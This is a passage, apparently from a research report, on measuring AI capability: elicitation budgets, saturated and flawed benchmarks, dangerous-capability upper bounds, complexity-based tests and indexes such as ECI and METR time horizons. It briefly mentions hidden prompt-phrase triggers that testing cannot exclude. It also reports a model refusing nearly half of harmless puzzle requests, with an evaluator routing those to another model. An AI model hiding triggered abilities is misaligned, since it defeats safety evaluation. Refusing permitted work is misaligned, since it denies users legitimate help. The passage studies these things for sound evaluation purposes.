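AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the failures look like a lack of ability. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours.

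More tokens don't always raise scores. On a set of health questions, every model's score stopped rising within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. But a plateau doesn't prove that a model has reached the limit of its ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a cap on turns or a time limit can produce the same flat curve.

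Evaluators can also let a model try several times. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems. It solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent tries, it has a 99.5% chance of solving it at least once in 50. Whether solving a problem once in many tries counts as an ability depends on whether anyone can pick out the correct answer. A computer can check a formal proof, so 49 failed proofs do little harm, but a correct medical diagnosis is of little use among 49 wrong ones if no one can tell which is right.

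### What further training adds

Developers can also train a finished model further, which changes its weights but not its size. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned through further training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This took only about 0.1% as much computation as its original training. Toolformer outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computation. In another of their examples, further training on carefully cleaned scientific text took about 10% of a model's original computation and improved its scores on mathematics tests more than a 67-fold increase in the original computation would have.

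Barnett and Thiergart note that further training can bring out an ability only if evaluators have suitable examples to train on. If a model could find a type of security flaw that no human knows about, nobody could supply examples of it. So even if a model fails at a dangerous task after being trained for it, the failure doesn't establish an upper bound on its ability.

An upper bound for a given size has to cover more possibilities than a bound for one set of weights, because it must hold for every network of that size. The scores of existing networks are lower bounds on what that size can achieve. Alibaba's two 27-billion-parameter models from April and August 2026 illustrate the difference. Perfect elicitation of the April model would have revealed its best score, but not how much better another network of the same size could be.

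### When the best systems reach the top

Tests also have a ceiling. Once the best systems answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer show which is better, which researchers call saturation. A perfect score shows that a system can answer the hardest questions on the test, but not how much harder the questions could get before it failed.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a collection of problems that can take a research mathematician days. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. It had corrected many of the problems between the two scores, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise this large.

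*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes another, much harder test from Epoch AI. It asks AI systems for computer-checkable proofs or disproofs of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 3% and four other systems solved none. The same model can therefore score 98% on one mathematics test and 3% on another. The 3% is again a lower bound, because Astra might solve more with a larger budget.

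Some evaluators avoid saturation by restricting the models. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens in one series of hacking tests because, without the limit, agents succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can manage. The limit makes it possible to compare models, but it also makes the published figures understate what the models can do. A better remedy would be tests that can generate questions of any difficulty.

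### Wrong answer keys

Errors in a test can create a false ceiling below 100%. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90%. This problem grows as AI improves, because a disagreement between the system and the key becomes more likely to come from an error in the key.

Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had made several more mistakes on their physics problems. They consulted the experts who had written the problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions and, after correcting them, saw that Astra's answers were right. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved it either, and its solution relies on a loose reading of the question.

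Ansari, Sun and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). They asked physicists to review six popular physics tests. On the three tests based on published exercises, the physicists blamed the question, the answer key or the grading software for 148 of the 152 failures they examined. In one case, a model had to find the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth on top. It answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The software gave this no credit, although it equals the key's answer, √6P/18.

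Corrections raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of this increase comes from the method, because the physicists looked only at questions that the model had repeatedly got wrong and removed the flawed ones. Flawed questions that it happened to get "right" stayed in. A test of condensed-matter physics gives cleaner evidence, because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. The model's score on that test rose from 61% to 87.2%.

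Mathematics tests have similar faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Earlier that year, Epoch AI found that a faulty grader had rejected correct solutions from several models. A score that stays below 100% may therefore reflect mistakes in the test, and only reviewing the individual failures can show whether it does.

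### Leaked questions and mislabelled tests

A correct answer proves that a system can produce that answer to a particular question, but not that it worked the answer out. If the questions and answers appear in the training data, a model may have memorized them. A few kilobytes are enough to store a short answer to each of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so even a tiny network could store them all without being able to do any mathematics.

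Test questions leak easily. An audit that Gringras and Salahshoor cite found that researchers testing ChatGPT had exposed about 4.7 million test questions and examples to its models within a year. Test makers can guard against this by keeping some questions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 secret problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%), the opposite of what we would expect if leaked answers had helped it.

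It can be hard to separate remembering from reasoning. Most agents did about as well on Chandra and colleagues' physics problems without web search as with it, although many require detailed formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. But the answers were unpublished, and the models had to adapt the formulas to new cases. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from repeating a known solution, which proves little, to combining known results in new ways, which is a normal part of research.

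They also warn that AI companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many problems a system attempted. This matters less for a lower bound on ability than for an estimate of reliability, which depends on how often the system fails. A single correct solution to an open problem shows what a system can do, provided that the solution wasn't already in the literature and humans didn't supply the main ideas.

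A test can also measure something other than the ability in its name. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that claims about capabilities need high construct validity, and suggests describing each task by the demands it makes, so that evaluators can predict how a system will do on new tasks.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that every score depends on a theory of capability, even if evaluators don't state it. The simplest theory, which most AI tests use without saying so, comes from the testing of people:

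score = ability + random error

If the errors are random, they cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson argue that this fails for AI, because a model's performance also shifts systematically with the wording of the questions, the model's settings and the surrounding conversation. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a test's questions correctly but loses 10 points because of an unfamiliar answer format. With 10,000 questions in that format, evaluators will get a precise estimate of 70%, and more questions won't bring it closer to 80%.

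In an experiment with seven open models, Jo and Wilson drew different conclusions from the same answers by changing the theory used to interpret them. Under one theory, ability ratings depended on how hard the questions were as well as how many the model got right, so a model with equal accuracy on two sets of questions received a lower rating on the easier set. Under another, which allowed for mistakes caused by a lack of world knowledge, the models' estimated skill at social reasoning went up. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of these theories is the correct one. They want evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean, which influences on the score they have allowed for, and whether the conclusion holds under other plausible theories.

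One objection is that developers use benchmarks as quick engineering checks and don't need a theory for that. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but point out that people often later cite the same scores as evidence of scientific progress. A benchmark that is good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot may be a poor basis for a claim about intelligence.

### IQ tests for machines

An IQ score ranks a person among other people rather than measuring intelligence on an absolute scale. Test makers give the questions to a large sample and set the average score at 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of the sample. The score also helps predict other abilities because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

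This pattern needn't hold for machines. Some IQ tests ask people to repeat a list of digits from memory, and few can repeat more than nine. Any computer can repeat a million, but that doesn't suggest it can also explain a proverb well. If a chatbot gets as many answers right as a person with an IQ of 130, it has outscored about 98% of people on those questions. That doesn't imply the chatbot would also outperform them in a job, though we might expect the person to.

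The time a person takes to answer partly reflects how easily they can solve the problem, but Jo and Wilson note that a chatbot's response time often depends on hardware and network delays. They suggest that the amount of reasoning a model does may be more informative.

Researchers could try to establish norms for machines instead. Jo and Wilson mention a 2024 study that found signs of a single underlying factor in the scores of language models. If the finding holds up, a model's performance on a few tests might predict its performance on many others. But a machine IQ based on this factor would rank models against one another in the set-ups researchers had tried, so it still wouldn't give an upper bound on their ability.

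### Upper bounds that depend on assumptions

Evaluators can draw a conclusion from failures if they add assumptions about the ways they haven't tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators should require AI developers to publish and defend these assumptions. They identify three for existing models:

- The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
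- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real one.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

The second assumption is easy to get wrong. A burglar who can't pick a lock may still persuade someone to open the door, so a lock-picking test would miss the danger.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers might be able to justify all three assumptions when the risk is misuse by humans. Evaluators then only have to use the model better than any attacker could, rather than find the best possible way of using it. In the formula for capability, this shrinks W to the ways that attackers could find. Developers can help by giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But attackers who steal the weights can do everything the evaluators can, and a government with enough money and expertise may do it better.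 When the risk is an AI system acting on its own, evaluators would need to get close to the true limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to show that they have.

Some AI safety researchers hope for a probabilistic upper bound instead of a guarantee. Evaluators would measure how a model's scores rise with the money and skill put into elicitation, and use the trend to predict what 10 or 100 times the effort would achieve. They might conclude that there is a 95% chance that nobody with a $1 million budget will get the model past a certain level within four years. If that level were dangerous, the developer would need stronger safeguards.

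AISI's figures illustrate such a prediction. With 20 times as many tokens, the best models could do hacking tasks about seven times as long, 14 hours instead of 2. If another 20-fold increase had the same effect, a billion tokens would be enough for tasks of about 98 hours. But this extrapolates from only two data points, and AISI's tasks aren't long enough to show how reliable the models are at that length. A new technique can also break the trend, as Naptime's scaffolding did.

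Forecasters could improve such predictions by checking how often earlier ones were right, and AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Sceptics reply that nobody knows whether abilities follow regular enough trends for this to work. Even if they do, the result would be a forecast about one model and a limited amount of effort. That is useful for deciding whether to release the model, but it doesn't prove anything about every network of its size.

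### What a finite set of tests can certify

Theorists have begun to work out when tests can support conclusions about untested tasks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) distinguishes claims about a model's average performance from claims about its performance on every task.

Average performance is easy to measure if evaluators can draw tasks at random from the kind of use they care about. About 400 random questions are enough to estimate a model's success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however large or complicated the model is. But the estimate applies only to the mix of questions the evaluators drew from. If they want the same guarantee for each of ten unrelated kinds of use, they need roughly ten times as many questions.

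When the kinds of use overlap, the same questions can serve several of them. Wu and colleagues show that for m kinds of use, the number of questions needed is at most of the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. V measures how far the kinds of use differ from a single well-chosen mixture of questions. If they are all similar, V is small and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of m.

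A claim about every task is much harder to establish. Wu and colleagues imagine a circuit that receives n bits and outputs 1 if it has made a mistake and 0 if it hasn't. An evaluator can choose inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside the circuit. With 30 bits, the circuit has about 1.07 billion possible inputs. One such circuit always outputs 0, while another outputs 1 for a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs at a random position and 0 everywhere else. An evaluator who tries 268,000 inputs has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block. If they all miss it, every output is 0, and the evaluator can't tell the perfect circuit from the one with 1,001 mistakes.

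The proof also applies if 1 stands for success at a dangerous task, so tests can't establish that a system lacks an ability. A model might do something only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible phrases of 20 tokens, far too many to try.

Tests can miss an ability even when the evaluator knows the system is small. A circuit needs fewer than 100 gates to check whether its input lies in the block, yet 268,000 tests are not enough to find the block reliably. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that the number of tests needed can grow exponentially with the length of the input, even when the circuit's size grows only in proportion to that length. An evaluator can therefore run far more tests than there are bits in the system's description and still miss what the system can do.

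Tests can show much more when evaluators know something about how the system works. Suppose they know that a circuit reports whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, but not which positions it uses. Two such circuits that use different positions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a circuit with the wrong positions has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. If researchers could show that a trained network is regular in a similar way, a modest number of tests might rule out abilities that nobody had seen. Wu and colleagues don't have such a result for language models, and they expect the limits they proved for circuits to hold for neural networks too.

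## Can a test's difficulty be fixed by theory instead of by human performance?

Theory can set an upper limit on a puzzle's difficulty, but the puzzle may be easier than that limit. A formula from 1973 gives the limit in bits before any person or machine has solved the puzzle, though the figure changes with the model used to calculate it. A 2026 test based on the formula includes puzzles that the strongest models tested mostly failed to solve, but so far the test covers only one kind of puzzle.

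Test makers usually rate a question by how many people or models answer it correctly, so they can't rate questions that nobody can answer yet. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) raised another objection to giving machines human intelligence tests. The tests aren't based on a mathematical definition, and fairly simple specialised programs can cheat on them.

### Program length plus running time

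The Kolmogorov complexity of a string counts only the length of the shortest program that produces it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced a measure that also counts how long the program runs:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(running time of p) : p produces x }

Suppose two programs print the same sequence. The first is 30 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, or 2^10, so its total is 30 + 10 = 40 bits. The second is 25 bits long but takes about a billion steps, or 2^30, so its total is 55 bits. If no other program is shorter or has a lower total, the sequence has a Kolmogorov complexity of 25 and a Kt of 40.

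The total measures the effort of finding the program by blind search. Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the computing time for every extra bit of length. A program of ℓ bits that needs τ steps therefore finishes after about 2^ℓ × τ steps of the whole search, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the total, ℓ + log₂ τ. At a billion steps per second, the search would finish running the first program after about 18 minutes and the second after more than a year.

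Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. Someone who has found a program with a total of 40 bits can abandon any other program once its total passes 40, so programs that run forever are no longer an obstacle. Legg and Hutter note the drawback that changing the universal machine alters Kt by a limited amount only if the machines can simulate each other without slowing down by more than a fixed factor.

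### The original C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt in 1998 to create the C-test, which resembles the letter-series questions in IQ tests. They generated the series with programs in a very simple language and rated each series's difficulty by its Kt, which they found by trying programs one after another.

A series can always continue in more than one way, so they kept only those for which no program of similar length gives a different next letter. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) illustrates this rule with two series. The series a, b, c, a is acceptable as an easy question because every short program that fits it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c is unacceptable because "write the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "write one a, then every later letter twice" gives d, and the two programs are about equally long.

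The C-test score adds up the share of series that someone solves at each level of difficulty, weighting all levels equally or the harder ones more. The Legg–Hutter score instead gives the simplest environments the most weight. Hernández-Orallo, who created the C-test, points out in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) that difficulties are less sensitive to the choice of machine than weights are. If another machine adds 5 bits to a task, a difficulty of 100 becomes 105, but the task's weight in the Legg–Hutter score falls to 1/32 of what it was.

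People who took the C-test did worse on series with a higher calculated difficulty, and their results agreed with their IQ scores. They solved very few series of difficulty 8 or higher. Calculating much higher difficulties was impractical. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of no formal definition of intelligence, other than the one behind the C-test, that had led to a usable test. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports the criticism that the C-test is static, since nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next. It is also easy to game, because the program that calculates the difficulties finds the simplest program for each series and so would get an excellent score, though it can't do anything else.

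### A language model as the reference machine

The simple language used in 1998 contains no knowledge of the world, so a program that lists the kings and queens of England would have to spell out every name. For C-test ONE, the new version, Hernández-Orallo replaced that language with language models. A "program" is now a description in ordinary English, such as "the kings and queens of England", and the model runs it by writing out the sequence.

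A description's length in bits depends on how predictable its words are under the model. Each token adds −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model assigns it given all the text before it. If a hint has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/16 and 1/1,024, its length is 1 + 4 + 10 = 15 bits. Counting tokens instead would assign about 17 bits to each one, however predictable it was.

An item's difficulty is the length of the shortest description that lets the model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model writes in the process. The model sees the start of the sequence first, so the description only has to supply what those terms don't reveal.

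One item begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and cycles through Michelin's three star ratings, the five basic tastes and the days of the week. The visible part stops just before the fifth taste, umami. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, went back to "sweet". The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but with "5 basic tastes" the model gave umami and the following terms correctly. The item's difficulty is 41.8 bits, the sum of 31.6 bits for the hint and log₂ 1,184 ≈ 10.2 bits for the 1,184 tokens the model generated.

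### How a weaker model can test stronger ones

A weak model can set hard questions because following a rule is much easier than discovering it. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, invented the rules and ran each one several times to check that it always gave the same sequence. It also wrote rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. If a rival took nearly as few bits to describe as the true sequence did at best, the software showed more terms or dropped the item. The required margin was the smallest number of bits needed for a phrase that adds an exception to a rule, which was 20.6 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B also had to continue the sequence with the help of at least one description. Of 151 items, 51 passed every check.

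In one of the hardest items, each term names a snooker ball and a number. To get the number for the nth term, a solver multiplies n by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds n, reverses the digits and halves the result if it is even. For the fourth ball, brown, which is worth 4 points, this gives 16, 256, 13, 17 and 71, so the term is "brown 71". Given the full rule, Qwen3-14B worked out the next 12 terms. The rule takes about 290 bits to state, and the item's difficulty is 303. Twelve models were then given 60 terms without the rule. Nearly all of them continued the colours correctly, but all 36 attempts at the full answer failed.

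### Twelve models on one scale

Hernández-Orallo tested four Claude models from Anthropic (Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), four Gemini models from Google (3.8 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 nano, and two small open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each had three attempts at every item and had to get the next five terms right. Success fell steadily as the calculated difficulty rose:

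| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that a harder item always had a lower success rate.

Hernández-Orallo measured each model's ability by fitting an S-shaped curve to its results and finding the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. That difficulty is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol (the strongest of the twelve models), 143 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 10 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and their rankings on the two measures had a correlation of +0.76.

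GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls to one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest item has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the 190-bit range between them the model's "supra-intelligence window". It shows how much room the test has left to measure stronger models.

The window contains only ten puzzles, and none lies between 303 and 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right answer in 27% of its attempts at these ten and solved two of them at least twice in three tries. With so few puzzles, its true solve rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The results show that a 14-billion-parameter model can certify puzzles that much stronger models mostly fail, but they only roughly locate the point where a strong model starts to fail.

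### How much do the bits mean?

The ability scale starts at zero and has no top, so the test won't saturate as long as someone can make harder items. But an item's difficulty is an upper limit, for two reasons. Kt measures the effort of a blind search, and a solver with a better method may need much less. The published figure is also the lowest total among the descriptions the software tried, and an untried description may have a lower one. One item, for example, lists month names spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered (yra1, yra2, hcr3). Qwen3-14B continued it with the hint "Month names reversed", for a total of 50.3 bits. The software never tried "Months reversed", which takes 1.5 fewer bits and might well have worked.

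The error can be larger at the top of the scale. Two of the ten hardest items have calculated difficulties of around 240 bits because their descriptions spell out lists such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these items in 61% and 78% of attempts. Solving a 240-bit item therefore doesn't prove an ability of 240 bits. To prove that, someone would have to show that no other description of the item comes to fewer bits, and there are far too many descriptions to check.

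A rule can also be short and quick to run but almost impossible to discover. A cryptographic hash fits in one line, yet it scrambles its input so thoroughly that the results look random. A model could fail such an item even if it solves most items with twice as many bits, because a hash doesn't allow the shortcuts that ordinary items do. The only reason the test contains no such items is that the reference model can't calculate a hash without a computer.

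The running-time term that Levin added has made almost no difference so far. Removing it changes the correlation with success only from −0.79 to −0.78, because even 12,000 tokens of working add only about 13.6 bits. The number of characters in each rule's original wording has a weaker correlation with success on the same items, at −0.68. Hernández-Orallo keeps the time term for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more once models reason for much longer.

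The figures also depend on the reference model. The item with reversed months is rated at 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, 114 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, because the latter two needed the whole rule instead of a short hint. The twelve models' abilities change more uniformly. With Qwen3-8B as the reference, they are all about 1.46 times as high, and the ranking hardly changes. But neither Qwen3-8B nor Phi-4-reasoning could certify any of the ten hardest items, so the top of the scale depends on Qwen3-14B alone.

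Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly half of the requests, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the cryptic sequences as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied roughly two fifths of the answers credited to Fable. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens before answering in about a third of its attempts, and these counted as failures. No model could use more than 16,000 tokens per answer, so an item in a model's window is only one that the model usually fails under these conditions.

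C-test ONE also contains only sequences, written in English and drawn mostly from Western culture. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step. The ability score could serve as the measure in a bound on intelligence, at least for this kind of reasoning, but the theory doesn't relate the score to the size of the network taking the test.

### SuperARC and its binary sequences

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, also start from Kolmogorov complexity but judge language models much more harshly. They gave models 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. A correct formula earns up to 1 point if it captures a pattern, up to 0.1 if it only lists the positions of the 1s, and up to 0.01 if it just prints the sequence. The exact amount depends on how much the formula compresses the sequence, and the final score is the average.

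GPT-4.5, which listed the positions of the 1s every time, had the highest score among the language models, 0.042. Several others printed every sequence and scored about 0.008. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every answer wrong and scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models are getting worse at abstraction and that language models are far from general intelligence. They give a perfect score to their own method, which runs a huge number of tiny programs to find short ones that produce a given sequence.

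These scores are weak evidence about intelligence. The method with the perfect score also supplies the complexity measure used for grading. Printing a sequence scores almost nothing, even when the sequence has no pattern and printing is close to the best possible answer, because most short binary sequences have no program much shorter than one that prints them. The zeros also probably understate ability. GPT-5.2 can surely copy a short string of digits, which would have scored as much as the models that printed everything. It may have attempted real formulas and got them wrong.

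The two tests also treat knowledge differently. The language models did much better when Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues included sequences of whole numbers. The researchers attributed this to memorised formulas and kept only the binary sequences for the main ranking. Hernández-Orallo counts knowledge as part of intelligence and gives his reference machine a large stock of it. He also objects that SuperARC, unlike the C-test, doesn't rule out rival continuations.

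### Compression as a measure of ability

Another approach is to measure how well a language model compresses text, which requires no questions, answer key or human baseline. A token to which the model gives probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to store. A model with a loss of 1.90, the estimated limit for 70 billion parameters with Chinchilla's training recipe, needs 1.90/ln 2 ≈ 2.7 bits per token, or about 0.7 bits per character if a token averages four characters. Anyone can measure this on fresh text.

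In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues compared models' bits per character with their average benchmark scores in knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics, which they used as a stand-in for intelligence. The points fell almost on a straight line, with better compressors scoring higher. The result therefore shows that two practical measures agree, and any weaknesses in the benchmarks also affect it.

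*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the same linear relationship should hold for programming. Earlier studies had treated code like any other text, but code has strict grammar and leaves no room for ambiguity. It also expresses abstractions explicitly, as functions and classes, while ordinary language mostly leaves them for the reader to infer.

A limit on how well a model of a given size can compress text doesn't by itself limit its benchmark scores. It would if the straight line held for every model. But how well a model compresses a given text depends only on its weights, while its scores also depend on how people run it, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles showed.

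## Which practical yardsticks replace a definition of intelligence?

Researchers and forecasters mostly measure AI ability in one of five ways: a combined score on many tests, a profile of separate abilities, the length of the tasks a system can finish, a comparison with people, or the share of paid work the system can do. These measures help them compare systems and track how fast the best ones are improving. Some of the scales have no upper end and others stop at the level of a human professional, so none of them sets a limit on how capable a system could become. The measures also don't include the size of the model.

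### One score from many tests

A single test covers only a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and tests on one scale, using a method similar to item response theory. Examiners use this theory to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same table of right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues treat AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

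score(m,b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

Suppose three mathematics tests have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, and α is 2 for each. The formula then predicts these scores:

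| Model's ability | Easy test (1) | Medium test (2) | Hard test (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

A new model that scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the medium one must have an ability of about 2, so we can expect it to score about 12% on the hard test. Real scores can be this far apart. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of a US mathematics competition for school students and 19% on FrontierMath.

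The difficulties aren't known in advance, so a program starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but these overlapped enough to link old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones.

The scale has no natural zero, because predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, which stays the same if we add 100 to all of them. The scale has no natural unit either, since we could multiply every ability and difficulty by 10 and divide every α by 10 without changing the predictions. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet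 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 160 is not twice as capable as one with 80, but Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

ECI also has no maximum. Predicted scores approach 100% but never reach it, so a model with perfect results on every benchmark could have any ability above a certain level, and only a harder test could narrow it down. The difficulty of the hardest tests is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well. If every model scores zero on a test, the method can't distinguish a test that is slightly too hard for them from an impossible one.

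Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

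A single number hides differences between models. Lee reports that Astra had 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one with images. They also mention an analysis that needed a second number, nicknamed "Claudiness", to describe models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. A single number also depends on the choice of tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice as much, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

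In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). When the tests in such an index become too easy, its makers replace them, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

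### A profile of separate abilities

Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to capture such differences in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their system, ADeLe, rates each test question on 18 scales, which include attention, logical reasoning, understanding other minds and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to 5 or more. A language model assigns the ratings by following written criteria, so they don't depend on how many people or models got the question right.

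To find a model's level on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the questions' ratings and find the rating at which the success rate falls to 50%. If a model correctly answers 95% of questions with a logic rating of 2, 80% of those rated 3, 50% of those rated 4 and 15% of those rated 5, its level for logical reasoning is 4. If its level for social science is only 2.5, it will probably fail a question that needs level 3 logic and level 4 social science, even though the logic is easy for it.

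Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. The predictions were right about 88% of the time for well-known models such as GPT-4o. The ratings also showed that some tests didn't measure what their names suggested. For example, a logical reasoning test based on civil service exams also required a good deal of specialised knowledge.

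The level at which a model starts to fail is a ceiling only for that model in that set-up, because better elicitation can raise it. The scales also depend on criteria that people wrote and a language model applied. Both the people and the model may be unable to tell how much harder one question is than another when the two questions are beyond them. The published profiles cover models from early 2025 and before, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026.

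### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR produced these figures. METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with instructions and a program to score the result. About four people attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times (for example, 2 hours for times of 1, 2 and 4 hours). For 29% of the tasks, it couldn't get usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, usually six times each.

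For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

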